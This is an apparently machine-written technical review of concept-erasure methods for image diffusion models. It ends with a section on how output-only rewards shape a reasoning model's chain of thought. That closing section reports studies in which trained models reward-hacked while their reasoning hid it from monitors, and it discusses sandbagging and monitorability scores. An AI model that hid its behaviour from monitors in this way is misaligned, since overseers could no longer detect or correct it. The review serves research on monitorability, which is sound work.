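A developer can also let the model finish the picture and then check it for the unwanted concept, instead of specifying a target for each step. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) does this with GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* used for text. The base model is FLUX.1 Schnell, which predicts the direction from noise towards a picture rather than the noise itself. The experiments use 12 steps per image, and training reinforces or discourages all 12 according to the result.

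To erase nudity, the method prompts the model for a nude picture and computes the reward

r = α · neutral + β · sensitive + γ · CLIP(x₀, c⊤).

The first two terms are scores from a nudity detector, with α positive and β negative. CLIP is a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and c⊤ is the prompt with the nudity removed. The reward is therefore highest for a safe picture of the rest of the scene. The paper explains that if the reward used only the detector scores, the model would overfit and stop drawing unrelated things properly. For objects and artistic styles, the erasure reward uses only the CLIP term.

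Some training batches use unrelated prompts and reward images that match the prompt and stay close to a stored reference image. The share of these batches rises when erasure is going well and falls when it isn't.

*FlowErase-OPD* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original FLUX model produced 602 exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, compared with 419 after ESD and 53 after reinforcement learning. ESD is a weak baseline for comparing reinforcement learning's outcome-level signal with a process-level one. Its designers built it for Stable Diffusion, where it removed 83% of nudity cases, but on FLUX it removed only 30% of the exposed body parts. *FlowErase-RL* itself describes methods designed for Stable Diffusion as ineffective on FLUX.

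On 30,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, the CLIP score rose from 31.33 to 32.57 after erasure. This rise is imperfect evidence of better image quality, because CLIP also supplies part of the reward the model was trained to increase.

### Comparing safe and unsafe images

Preference training uses pairs of images instead of a numerical reward. For erasure, each pair has an unsafe image and a safe one, and training makes the safe one more likely relative to the unsafe one. Ordinary preference training often fails to suppress a concept fully, so DUO, a preference method, adds data and regularisation designed for erasure.

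*EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested DUO and ESD on the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. On 142 prompts from I2P, a detector found nudity in 16.9% of images after DUO and 13.3% after ESD. On 10,000 COCO captions, the CLIP score was 26.38 for the original model, 26.36 after DUO and 25.86 after ESD. DUO, the outcome-level method, therefore erased slightly less but did less damage. This is closer to a fair test than the one on FLUX, although the two methods also differ in their training data and in how they protect other content.

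### Deciding what the model should draw instead

A reward tells the model which images are better, but not how often it should draw each of the acceptable ones. A model can earn a high score by drawing the same few safe pictures every time. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, avoid this by first defining the distribution of images that the edited model should produce:

p_new(x|y) ∝ p_old(x|y) · exp(−E(x)).

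Here y is the prompt, x is a finished image, and E(x) is its "forget energy", which measures how strongly the image shows the concept. Of all distributions that keep the average energy below a chosen limit, the one with this form is closest to the original model.

TILDE calculates the energy from s, the CLIP similarity between the image and descriptions of the concept. The energy is zero if s is below a threshold τ and λ(exp(α(s − τ)) − 1) otherwise, where λ scales the energy and α sets how steeply it rises with s. For characters, George and colleagues use α = 10 and τ = 0.22.

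Suppose a developer wants to erase Mickey Mouse and sets λ = 5. Given the prompt "a cartoon mouse", the original model produces three kinds of picture, and the pictures of Mickey have a similarity of 0.30. The percentages and similarities are invented.

| Picture | Share before | Energy | Share in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey Mouse | 50% | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| A brown mouse | 30% | 0 | 59.9% |
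| A grey mouse | 20% | 0 | 39.9% |

The ratio of brown to grey mice stays at three to two. A method that only maximises the reward would not necessarily preserve this ratio, because brown and grey mice both receive the maximum reward.

The formula is weaker when the prompt names the concept, because it can only redistribute probability among pictures the original model already draws for that prompt. If the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces Mickey 99.9% of the time, the same energy leaves him in about 69% of the target distribution. Reducing that to 1% would require an energy of about 11.5.

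The goal behind ESD fits the same formula, with E(x) = η log P(c|x). But this energy has no threshold, so making a picture less like a Van Gogh lowers the energy even when the picture is already unlike one. When George and colleagues removed the threshold from TILDE and erased the Pokémon character Pikachu, the model never drew Pikachu, but it drew related characters correctly only 8% of the time, compared with 76% with the threshold. The missing threshold may be one reason ESD damages neighbouring concepts, though the experiment didn't test ESD.

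### Getting a final score back to each step

TILDE's target describes finished images, so the method still has to work out how each denoising step should change. It does this with a "continuation weight" F for every half-denoised picture. The weight is large if the picture is likely to end up free of the concept and small if it is likely to end up showing it. The edited model should then favour next pictures with larger weights:

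P_new(next | current) / P_old(next | current) = F(next) / F(current).

When these ratios are multiplied along a whole trajectory, the intermediate weights cancel, as the intermediate values do in potential-based shaping, leaving only the first and last weights. The first weight is the same for all random noise, and the last is exp(−E), so the finished images follow the target distribution.

The true weights are unknown, so TILDE estimates the direction in which they increase. Any noise prediction implies a guess at the finished image, which CLIP can score. TILDE calculates which small change to the partly denoised image would lower the guess's energy. It gives this direction little influence when the image is almost pure noise and more as the image becomes clear. A small additional network learns to correct the estimate. Because CLIP scores a guess at the clean image, it doesn't need retraining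 on noisy images, unlike the classifiers that Black and colleagues discussed.

TILDE therefore has features of both outcome and process supervision. Its goal is a distribution over finished images, but the training signal at each step depends on a partly denoised image. The mathematical guarantee holds if the ratios are exactly right at every step, which training encourages but can't ensure.

The Pikachu experiments compare TILDE directly with plain reward maximisation, using the algorithm from Black and colleagues. Both methods used the same energy and trained the same kind of low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights. TILDE removed Pikachu from 99% of images and reward maximisation from 98%, but TILDE kept 88% accuracy on unrelated prompts, while reward maximisation kept only 33%. Because the energy was the same, the damage to unrelated content came from how training used it.

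### Learning from whole denoising paths

EraseFlow, a method from Kusumba and colleagues, erases a concept by training the model on complete paths from noise to image. It pairs the unwanted prompt, such as "nudity", with a safe one, such as "fully dressed". It generates a path with the safe prompt, then trains the model to follow that path when given the unwanted prompt.

The training rule, called trajectory balance, comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce results in proportion to a reward:

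Z · ∏ p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = R · ∏ q(x_t | x_{t−1}).

The product on the left is the probability that the model, prompted with the unwanted concept c, takes each denoising step on the path. The product on the right is the probability of the same path in reverse, with noise added at each step. R is the reward and Z is a scaling factor that the model learns. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

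Kusumba and colleagues first set R using a model that scored how much better the finished image matched the safe prompt than the unwanted one. They then replaced this score with a constant reward for every path generated from the safe prompt, so training no longer scored any image. On the 142 I2P prompts, the detector found nudity in 2.1% of images after training with the scored reward and 2.8% after training with the constant. On 1,000 adversarial prompts from the MMA-Diffusion set, the constant did better, with 0.6% compared with 1.7% for the scored reward.

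The constant-reward version is process-level because its loss depends on the probabilities of the individual steps, even though it combines them into one number for the path. The comparison suggests that developers don't need to score finished images when they can name a safe alternative. However, it doesn't isolate the effects of the two signals, because the scored version learned from paths generated with the unwanted prompt.

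The paper proves that if the loss reaches zero, the unwanted prompt will produce the same distribution of images as the safe one. This guarantee covers only that prompt, so other prompts could still produce the unwanted concept.

### Turning finished-image rewards into step targets

Rewards on finished images work less well for erasing many concepts at once. Sun and colleagues used FlowErase-RL to erase 12 concepts from FLUX together, including nudity, several objects and several artistic styles. The model produced 168 exposed body parts on I2P, compared with 53 when nudity was the only target. Its images of ordinary scenes also became much worse. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images differs from a reference set, rose from 21.98 to 64.74.

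FlowErase-OPD splits the work into two stages. It first trains 12 separate models with finished-image rewards, each to erase one concept. These models then act as teachers for a single student. The student generates a complete path, and at every step training moves its next picture towards the one that the relevant teacher would produce from the same half-denoised picture. The loss adds up the squared differences,

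½ Σ_t ‖μ_student(x_t, t) − μ_teacher(x_t, t)‖²,

where μ is the predicted next picture. The original model serves as a thirteenth teacher on ordinary prompts, to keep the student from drifting.

The student's images contained 66 exposed body parts and had an FID of 21.11. Each teacher had learned from an outcome-level signal, and the student learned from the teachers through a process-level signal. The result shows that a developer can judge finished images and still give a model detailed feedback on its steps. It doesn't show that step targets are better in themselves, because the student also benefited from having 12 separately trained, specialised teachers.

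### Cost, precision and damage

Outcome-level training doesn't always take longer. Kusumba and colleagues measured training times of 45 minutes for ESD, 12 for DUO and 2.8 for EraseFlow. Peak memory use rose in the same order, from 12 GB for ESD to 27 GB for DUO and 42 GB for EraseFlow. TILDE takes three to five hours per concept on one A100 graphics processor, mainly because it generates complete paths and computes computationally intensive gradients through the denoising network.

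George and colleagues made the widest comparison of precision, testing the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 20 new prompts per concept and eight images per prompt. A vision-language model judged whether each image contained the concept. Each cell below gives three percentages: how often the erased concept was absent, how often the model still drew related concepts correctly, and how often it drew unrelated ones correctly. Before erasure, the model's accuracy was 89%.

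| Method | Objects | Characters | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (non-cross-attention layers) | 74 / 58 / 79 | 97 / 36 / 77 | 55 / 81 / 84 |
| DUO | 91 / 76 / 88 | 97 / 46 / 86 | 56 / 49 / 87 |
| EraseFlow | 82 / 53 / 72 | 99 / 16 / 57 | 86 / 52 / 72 |
| TILDE | 97 / 72 / 86 | 99 / 64 / 87 | 88 / 76 / 84 |

TILDE removed the concept at least as often as the other three methods in every category. DUO did less damage to unrelated content than ESD, as it had in Kusumba and colleagues' test, but it did much worse on related styles. Erasing a character did the most damage to related concepts. After EraseFlow erased a character, the model drew related characters correctly only 16% of the time.

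This result is hard to reconcile with Kusumba and colleagues' tests, where EraseFlow had a better FID on COCO captions than the original model and only a slightly lower CLIP score. Averages over everyday scenes can hide damage to concepts closely related to the removed one. The tests also used different concepts, and in each paper the researchers' own method did best. A small lead in one of these tables is therefore weak evidence for either kind of signal.

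Kusumba and colleagues did find the same trade-off for ESD when they erased small details, such as the Nike logo on a shoe or the wings of a Pegasus. They used ten prompts per detail and generated ten images per prompt. ESD scored 94 out of 100 for removing the detail, and EraseFlow scored 82. On a score that also included whether the rest of the picture stayed intact, ESD scored 59 and EraseFlow 76.

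The methods also differ in the half-denoised pictures on which they train the model.

| Method | Source of the training pictures | Steps corrected |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | The edited model, prompted with the concept's name | One step per update, from anywhere in the run |
| FlowErase-RL | The edited model, with prompts that include the concept and ordinary prompts | All 12 steps, with the same advantage |
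| TILDE | The edited model, with varied prompts for the concept | 5 of 50 steps on each path |
| EraseFlow | The model, with the safe prompt | 20 of 50 steps, half of them from the last 10 |
| FlowErase-OPD | The student, with prompts for each concept and ordinary prompts | All 12 steps, each with its own target |

EraseFlow trains the model only on pictures from denoising paths that lead to a safe image. The model learns to start along such a path when given the unwanted prompt, but its training includes no half-denoised pictures from paths that lead to the concept. ESD, TILDE and the two FlowErase methods train on those pictures too, at least until the edited model stops producing them.

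## Does an erased concept survive in the intermediate denoising steps?

An image model edited to erase a concept may keep it out of finished pictures but still be able to draw it in the later denoising steps. If the edit steers the early steps away from the concept, the later steps never receive a picture that contains it, so ordinary use doesn't show whether they could still draw it.

*Unlearning or Concealment?* (Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual measures overlook the intermediate steps because they score only the finished image. In its test, the original model runs the first part of the denoising process with a prompt for the concept, and the edited model finishes the picture. In the illustrated examples, the original model ran a quarter of the steps. A model that ESD had edited to erase Van Gogh's style then finished the picture in that style, and a model edited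 with a different method did the same for Greg Rutkowski's style. A third method, SDD, passed the test for nudity. SDD trains the noise prediction for the concept's name to match the prediction without a prompt, so it supervises individual steps, as ESD does.

Lu and colleagues ran this completion test on seven methods, as part of a study that generated more than 100,000 images.

### Steering away or destroying

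Lu and colleagues asked whether an edit only interferes with guidance, the prompt's influence on the picture, or makes the concept itself improbable even without a prompt. The completion test should distinguish the two. If the edit only interferes with guidance, the model can still finish a picture that already contains the concept, but if the concept itself has become improbable, the model should fail to finish it.

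The two mechanisms should also produce different replacements. A prompt for "church" should consistently produce the same related concept if guidance still works but the concept is gone, and varied images if guidance is broken. Lu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of several edits and compared the resulting images. Gradient ascent and Task Vector, two of the methods in the table below, tended to settle on a consistent replacement, while ESD produced more varied ones. This is weaker evidence than the completion test because, as they acknowledge, steering away can also produce a consistent replacement.

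All seven methods edited Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | How it changes the model |
|---|---|
| UCE | Calculates new cross-attention weights directly, so that the concept's name stops leading to the concept |
| RECE | Repeats a similar calculation to remove text representations that would still bring the concept back |
| ESD-x | Corrects noise predictions by training the cross-attention layers |
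| ESD-u | Makes the same correction by training the other layers |
| Task Vector | Trains a copy to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction |
| Gradient ascent | Reverses ordinary training, so that the model gets worse at removing noise from pictures of the concept |
| STEREO | Searches for prompts that bring the concept back, then trains against them |

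The researchers erased 13 concepts, one at a time. Ten were objects, such as a church, a golf ball, a chainsaw and a breed of spaniel, and three were art styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). An image classifier checked whether the object appeared in each picture. According to the paper's appendix, the classifier's averages leave out the styles.

### Finishing a half-made picture

In the completion test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table shows how often the classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts that the edited model was supposed to keep.

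| Method | Ordinary prompt | After 5 original steps | After 10 original steps | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

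The classifier recognised the concept in 78.0% of the pictures that the unedited model generated on its own. UCE blocked the concept almost completely on ordinary prompts. But when the unedited model ran the first ten of the 50 steps and the UCE-edited model ran the other 40, the concept appeared about four-fifths as often as it did without the edit.

A clean final image doesn't show that the later steps have lost the concept. ESD-u and gradient ascent look equally good on ordinary prompts, with detection rates of 1.0% and 0.6%. After five original steps, ESD-u's rate was about 30 times as high. This difference is far larger than the reported spreads of 3.2 points for ESD-u and 0.6 for gradient ascent, but ESD-u's rise from 32.5% to 36.9% between the two versions of the test is small enough to be chance.

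STEREO produced the concept least often on ordinary prompts, but still produced it in about a fifth of pictures after ten original steps. The true figure may be higher. Lu and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how closely each picture matched the concept's name, and STEREO's score rose from 19.6 on ordinary prompts to 27.8 after ten original steps, slightly above ESD-u's 27.5. The unedited model scored 30.2. STEREO's pictures may therefore have regained much of the concept's general appearance without becoming clear enough for the classifier to detect it.

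Gradient ascent's CLIP score barely changed, from 24.3 to 24.5. Its score on ordinary prompts was the highest of the seven methods, even though the classifier almost never recognised the concept. We would expect this if the prompt still led the model to related content but the concept itself was gone.

Attacks on the prompt don't reliably predict how a model will do on the completion test. One automated search for adversarial prompts brought the concept back in only 7.2% of RECE's pictures, but RECE completed the concept in 36.5% of pictures after five original steps. A stronger search, which optimises the text representation directly, brought the concept back in 58.2% of pictures for RECE and 0.6% for gradient ascent. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) argues more generally that audits of concept erasure should examine the generation process itself.

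### Filling gaps and adding noise

Inpainting is another way to supply visual context. Lu and colleagues blanked out a central square covering about a fifth of each picture of the concept and had the edited model fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% of pictures after gradient ascent and 69.1% after UCE, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model. These rates are weak evidence about the edit because the classifier saw the whole picture, about four-fifths of which came from the original.

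The CLIP score inside the filled square is more informative.

| Method | CLIP score inside the filled square |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 29.5 |
| UCE | 26.9 |
| ESD-x | 26.8 |
| RECE | 26.3 |
| Task Vector | 25.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 |
| ESD-u | 23.9 |
| STEREO | 22.7 |

Task Vector did well in the completion test but filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. ESD-u, which often finished the concept in the completion test, scored slightly lower here than gradient ascent. Scores vary by 2 to 3 points between runs, so the order of methods with similar scores means little, but the test does not support the idea that gradient ascent removes concepts more thoroughly than ESD-u.

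Another test adds extra random noise after each denoising step. This makes the image vary more as it forms, so it may reach a region where the model can still draw the concept. For each prompt, the researchers generated 24 images with different amounts of noise and kept the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. The classifier detected the concept in 30.7% of the selected images for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u, 21.9% for UCE, 13.0% for RECE, 11.0% for Task Vector, 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO.

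Keeping the best of 24 images raises the rate even if the noise has no effect. If each image had an independent 1% chance of showing the concept, at least one of the 24 would show it 21% of the time. This makes the high rates hard to compare with those for ordinary prompts. The low rates for gradient ascent and STEREO are more impressive, because the concept had 24 chances to appear.

Some of the effect also appears without an attack, when a user switches to another common sampler. With the standard sampler in these experiments, which adds no randomness after the starting noise, the edited models produced the concept close to 0% of the time. With common samplers that do add some randomness, the concept appeared in about 13% of images for ESD-u, 20% for ESD-x and 17 to 18% for UCE.

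The published version of the study adds a test in which a small classifier guides each denoising step towards the concept. Lu and colleagues report that this test revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other tests. They conclude that most existing methods steer the model away from a concept rather than destroying it, and that no single test is enough. Their two mechanisms don't separate the methods cleanly, since Task Vector and STEREO each appear to destroy the concept on some tests and to steer away from it on others.

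### The cost of destroying a concept

The methods that resisted completion best also did the most damage to the model's ability to generate other concepts. For each erased concept, Lu and colleagues had the model generate ten pictures of each of the other 12. The classifier recognised 52.2% of these pictures after gradient ascent and 75.0% after UCE. The paper doesn't report this rate for the unedited model, but the 78.0% from the completion test is a reasonable guide because both tests use the same concepts. On that basis, UCE lowered the rate by about 3 percentage points and gradient ascent lowered it by about 26, or a third.

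This raises the possibility that gradient ascent passed the completion test because it had damaged the model overall. General damage can't be the whole explanation, because the model drew the other concepts in around half of the pictures but finished the erased one in at most 3.2%. A cleaner check would be to have the edited model finish half-made pictures of concepts that nobody erased. If it often failed at those too, its low rate on the erased concept would be weaker evidence that the concept was erased.

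Task Vector did somewhat better than STEREO, with lower detection rates after completion and less damage. The trade-off between erasure and damage is therefore not fixed, and a better method might improve on it further.

### Why two step-level methods came out differently

Gradient ascent and ESD both use process-level signals, because each compares the model's noise prediction at an individual denoising step with a target. If supervising individual steps were enough to remove a concept from them, both methods should have passed the completion test.

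ESD trains the model to make a prediction that leads away from the concept when given the concept's name. Gradient ascent adds noise to images of the concept and trains the model to predict that noise less accurately, without specifying what it should predict instead. The completion test measures how well the model removes noise from a picture of the concept, so it makes sense that gradient ascent does well on it.

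The methods also train on different pictures. Lu and colleagues gave gradient ascent 500 images of each concept, generated by the original model, so its training pictures came from images of the concept at every noise level. ESD's training pictures come from the model being edited, so fewer of them contain the concept as the edit takes effect. Training may therefore stop correcting how the later steps handle pictures containing the concept, even though those steps can still complete such pictures. This would explain ESD's results, but nobody has tested it by training ESD on the same pictures as gradient ascent.

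Lu and colleagues also trained ESD for fewer updates than Gandikota and colleagues did in the original work (200 rather than 1,000), so a longer run might have done better. They limited gradient ascent to 60 updates for most concepts and 10 for two, because longer runs are known to ruin the model.

The comparison between ESD-x and ESD-u is more controlled, because they use the same training target on different layers. After ten steps by the original model, ESD-x finished the concept in 54.8% of pictures and ESD-u in 36.9%. ESD-x does not change the layers that ESD-u trains, and those layers also process the partly denoised picture. A developer who wants to remove a concept from the later steps therefore has to choose the target, the training pictures and the layers, as well as whether to supervise steps at all.

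### How much of the concept comes from the half-made picture?

The completion test has an obvious weakness because the original model, which can still generate the erased concept, runs the first denoising steps. If the partly denoised image already contains a golf ball, the edited model may only be finishing it.

There is good evidence that the early denoising steps contain much of a concept. *Concept Corrector* (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 50 steps and examined the finished image that the model predicts from each partly denoised one. Shapes such as bodies and birds became recognisable during the initial steps, while details that identify Van Gogh's style came later. *Whispers in the Noise* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) switched between the original and edited models partway through and found that the early steps largely settle the concept and that erasure acts mainly on those steps.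 The timing also varies between concepts. *SDErasure* reports that each concept depends on a narrow set of critical steps, so five steps from the original model may reveal most of one concept and little of another.

However, the half-made picture can't explain the differences between methods. The test was the same for all seven, yet after ten original steps their rates ranged from 3.2% to 62.1%.

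The objection does undermine the absolute figures, because nobody knows how often a model that had never learned the concept would complete a half-made picture of it. Such a model might well turn a white, dimpled sphere into something classified as a golf ball. If it did so 20% of the time, ESD-u's 36.9% would indicate much less residual capability than it seems to, and STEREO's 21.2% would indicate almost none. Gradient ascent's 3.2% would mean that the model spoils pictures of golf balls, which is different from never having learned about them. Finding the real rate would require training a model from scratch without the concept and giving it the same half-made pictures.

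Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, faced the same problem with a different test. Without changing the prompt or weights, they added a fixed pattern to the edited model's internal activity as it generated the image. The pattern came from the original model's response to the concept. As a control, they added a random pattern of matching size. They tested six erasure methods and 13 concepts.

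A detector found cats in 74% of images after ESD-x and 10% after ESD-u, and in none with the random pattern. ESD-x was also easier to reverse than ESD-u for trucks and fire hydrants, which agrees with the completion test. Bicycles, however, returned every time after either method. Monet's style never returned after any of the six erasure methods. These results are exploratory, and each is the better result from two ways of choosing where to add the pattern. Some images counted as recoveries contained only textures or parts of the concept.

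The random control shows that not every disturbance of that size brings the concept back. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the edited model may be building the concept from information supplied by the test pattern itself.

Both tests therefore measure whether a model can use a cue about the concept, which is a weaker ability than producing the concept unaided. This ability can still matter to a developer. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) points out that image-editing software often starts from a noisy version of an existing picture, which inherently preserves information about the concept. In such software, a model edited to remove the concept would regularly receive cues that ordinary prompt tests leave out.

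### The missing test for finished-image training

Neither Lu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested a method that learns from a score on finished images. Some of the methods they tested train on individual steps, and others, such as UCE, calculate new weights without either kind of training signal. The tests therefore show that step-level training can leave a concept in the later steps, but not whether outcome-level training does better or worse.

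Researchers who train on finished images have mostly checked robustness with prompts. For example, in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026) reward the model when a finished image doesn't contain the concept. They add a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from each partly denoised picture. Each step's credit is the actual reward minus this prediction. If the final reward is 9 out of 10 and the critic predicted 4 early on and 8.8 near the end, the early step gets +5 and the late one +0.2. They tested robustness with an automated search for adversarial prompts, which can't show what the later steps would do with a picture that already contains the concept. Kusumba and colleagues describe earlier reinforcement learning methods as brittle and vulnerable to adversarial attack, but this too is a different weakness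 from a concept surviving in the intermediate steps.

No one appears to have published a completion test of a model trained on finished-image scores, so the two signals can't yet be compared directly. There is reason to expect, though, that such a model's late steps could still produce the concept. At the start of training, many images contain the concept, and their low scores discourage every step that led to them, including the late ones. Once the early steps have learned to avoid the concept, every image scores well. In GRPO, equal scores within a group make every advantage zero, so the erasure reward stops changing the model and the late steps keep any remaining ability to produce the concept. With a critic, the predicted reward rises to match the actual reward, and the credit shrinks in the same way.

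If this reasoning is right, the weakness comes from where the training trajectories start. A developer could start some of them from partly denoised images of the concept and still score only the finished image, which would again train the late steps to remove the concept. A fair comparison would train two copies of one base model, one supervised on final images and the other on intermediate steps. It would match the two for performance on ordinary prompts and damage to other concepts, then have both finish the same partly denoised images.

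## What happens to the reasoning when only the answer is penalised?

A penalty on the answer can teach a reasoning model to stop mentioning a behaviour it still carries out. This can happen even if no judge reads the chain of thought, because the same update trains both the reasoning and the answer.

### How the penalty reaches the reasoning

A model's response is one sequence of tokens, z₁ to z_L, with the reasoning first and the answer last. Given a question q, the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

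π(z | q) = ∏ π(z_t | z_<t, q),

where z_<t is everything written before token t. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to raise the expected reward, which is each possible response's reward R times its probability, added up. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. This gives

∇E[R] = E[R · Σ_t ∇ log π(z_t | z_<t, q)].

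The sum has one term for each token, and the reward R is a single number that multiplies every term, even though the developer computed it from the answer alone. Using the advantage in place of R reduces noise without changing the direction of the expected update. In the example below, the advantage is the reward minus the average reward.

Suppose a coding model is equally likely to write a candid thought, which mentions a shortcut, or a neutral one, which doesn't. Its answer takes the shortcut after 80% of the candid thoughts and 20% of the neutral ones. A checker reads only the answers and deducts 1 for every shortcut, so the average reward is −0.5.

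| Response | Share of responses | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid thought, flagged answer | 40% | −1 | −0.5 |
| Candid thought, clean answer | 10% | 0 | +0.5 |
| Neutral thought, flagged answer | 10% | −1 | −0.5 |
| Neutral thought, clean answer | 40% | 0 | +0.5 |

The candid thought's average advantage is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.3, and the neutral thought's is +0.3. Training therefore makes candid thoughts rarer, even though no judge reads the thoughts.

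The model can reduce the penalty by changing its answers or its thoughts. If it changed only its thoughts, and ended up always writing neutral ones, flagged answers would fall from 50% to 20% of responses. But a monitor reading the thoughts could have caught 80% of the flagged answers before training and could catch none of them afterwards. Flagged answers with no warning in the reasoning would have doubled, from 10% to 20% of responses.

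Real training changes the choice of thought and the choice of answer at the same time. If training can adjust the log-odds of each choice separately, the initial gradient has a size of 0.15 for the choice of thought and 0.08 for the choice of answer after either thought, so the thoughts change faster than the answers in this example.

Penalising only the answer discourages candid reasoning only while such reasoning leads to more flagged answers. This pressure disappears if the model learns to avoid flagged answers whether or not its reasoning is candid. The penalty can also encourage candid reasoning. For example, a model might write that hard-coding the result would pass the tests but the user wants a working function, and then write the function. Penalising shortcuts in the answer would make this kind of reasoning more common.

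### Rewarding bad answers

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Yan and Hewitt (2026), tests what happens to the reasoning when rewards depend only on outputs. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point. In each pair, the control model received a true reward, which matched the instruction in the prompt, and the other model received a misspecified reward, which favoured something else.

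| Task | Instruction in the prompt | True reward favours | Misspecified reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Stay within a word limit | Responses within the limit | Responses over the limit |
| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Equal scores, since people had liked both equally | 0.9 for the response by Google's Gemini, 0.1 for the one by Anthropic's Claude |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Code that passes all ten tests | Code that passes at least one test and fails at least one |

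The experiments used three base models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, with three random seeds for each run. The models trained on misspecified rewards hacked 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the controls. All of the controls' "hacks" came from the coding task, where an honest attempt can also fail some of the tests.

A separate language model then acted as the monitor. It was given the question, the instruction and the chain of thought, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal or a different one. It flagged only about 18% of the hacking responses. In the length task, the reasoning was mostly about how to stay within the limit, while the output could be three times too long. In the judging task, the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response.

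The coding results varied widely between runs. When the reasoning contained a draft of the program, the monitor could look for the bug in that draft. In some runs, the reasoning of the two OpenAI models shrank to phrases such as "Output code", so the monitor had nothing to check.

This evidence about penalties is indirect, because the study rewards a bad behaviour rather than penalising one. The mechanism also differs from the one in the worked example. These models rarely hacked before training, so there was little reasoning that openly discussed hacks for training to remove. Training reinforced whatever reasoning preceded the rewarded outputs, and Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mostly reason about what is in the prompt. Still, the results show that training on outputs alone can change what a model does without a matching change in its written reasoning. A penalty on outputs works through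 the same kind of update.

### Scoring how much a monitor can catch

The 18% figure leaves out false alarms. Yan and Hewitt therefore also used a monitorability score from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI. Its basic form is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of bad responses the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of good responses it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that flips a coin scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Guan and colleagues chose this score because, unlike accuracy, it stays the same when only the frequency of the bad behaviour changes, which makes it suitable for comparing models at different points in training.

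In some cases, a share of the bad outputs would have occurred anyway. In the coding task, gpt-oss-20b hacked 67% of the time with the misspecified reward and 15% with the true one. The misspecified reward therefore accounts for at least (0.67 − 0.15) / 0.67, or 78%, of the hacks. A second version of the score, the intervention score, gives full marks for sensitivity to a monitor that flags at least this share. It divides the share the monitor flags by the required share, caps the result at 1, and multiplies it by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one for each model in the pair.

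Suppose the monitor flags 40% of the hacks and leaves alone 90% of the hacking model's other responses and 95% of the control's responses. The intervention score is then (0.40 / 0.78) × √(0.90 × 0.95), or about 0.47.

The average intervention score was 0.13. A simpler score, measuring whether the reasoning reveals which of the two rewards the model was trained on, averaged 0.17. Both are below the coin-flipping monitor's 0.25, but this doesn't make coin-flipping the better choice. A monitor that catches 18% of hacks and never raises a false alarm scores only 0.18, while the coin-flipping monitor scores higher despite flagging half of all good responses.

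A better monitor helped only when the reasoning contained something to detect. Replacing the older gpt-4.1-mini with gpt-5.6-luna, the monitor used for the figures above, raised the two scores by 0.09 and 0.12 on average. The scores rose on the length and coding tasks but not on the judging task.

Reasoning can also carry information that a monitor fails to use. When Yan and Hewitt gave untrained models the length-trained models' reasoning to write the output from, between 85% and 93% of the outputs exceeded the word limit. The reasoning contained no explicit plan to break the limit, but it listed so many topics that a long response followed. The problem also did not depend on an open contradiction between the prompt and the reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the prompt, the average intervention score on this task barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.19.

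OpenAI's own results are more reassuring. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the frontier models they studied. Monitorability did seem to decline during a large training run on one test, which measured sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers badly to hide what it can do. A follow-up paper, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), traced this decline to noise. Late in the run, many of the supposed cases of sandbagging were ordinary mistakes, so the reasoning contained no plan to sandbag that a monitor could find.

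The two sets of results can both be right. OpenAI's researchers tested a broad range of behaviours, while Yan and Hewitt tested the specific behaviour their training had rewarded. A developer who penalises one behaviour and checks monitorability only on general tests could miss a loss of monitorability confined to that behaviour.

### Putting the reward into words

Yan and Hewitt also found a way to make the reasoning more informative without knowing the hack in advance. Every ten steps of the first training run, they saved responses to 50 held-out questions, along with the rewards. They gave a language model the responses to the five questions whose rewards varied most, and it proposed eight descriptions of what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most increased an untrained model's reward when they added it to the prompt. For the judging task, one such description was that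 the reward favoured Gemini's response regardless of quality.

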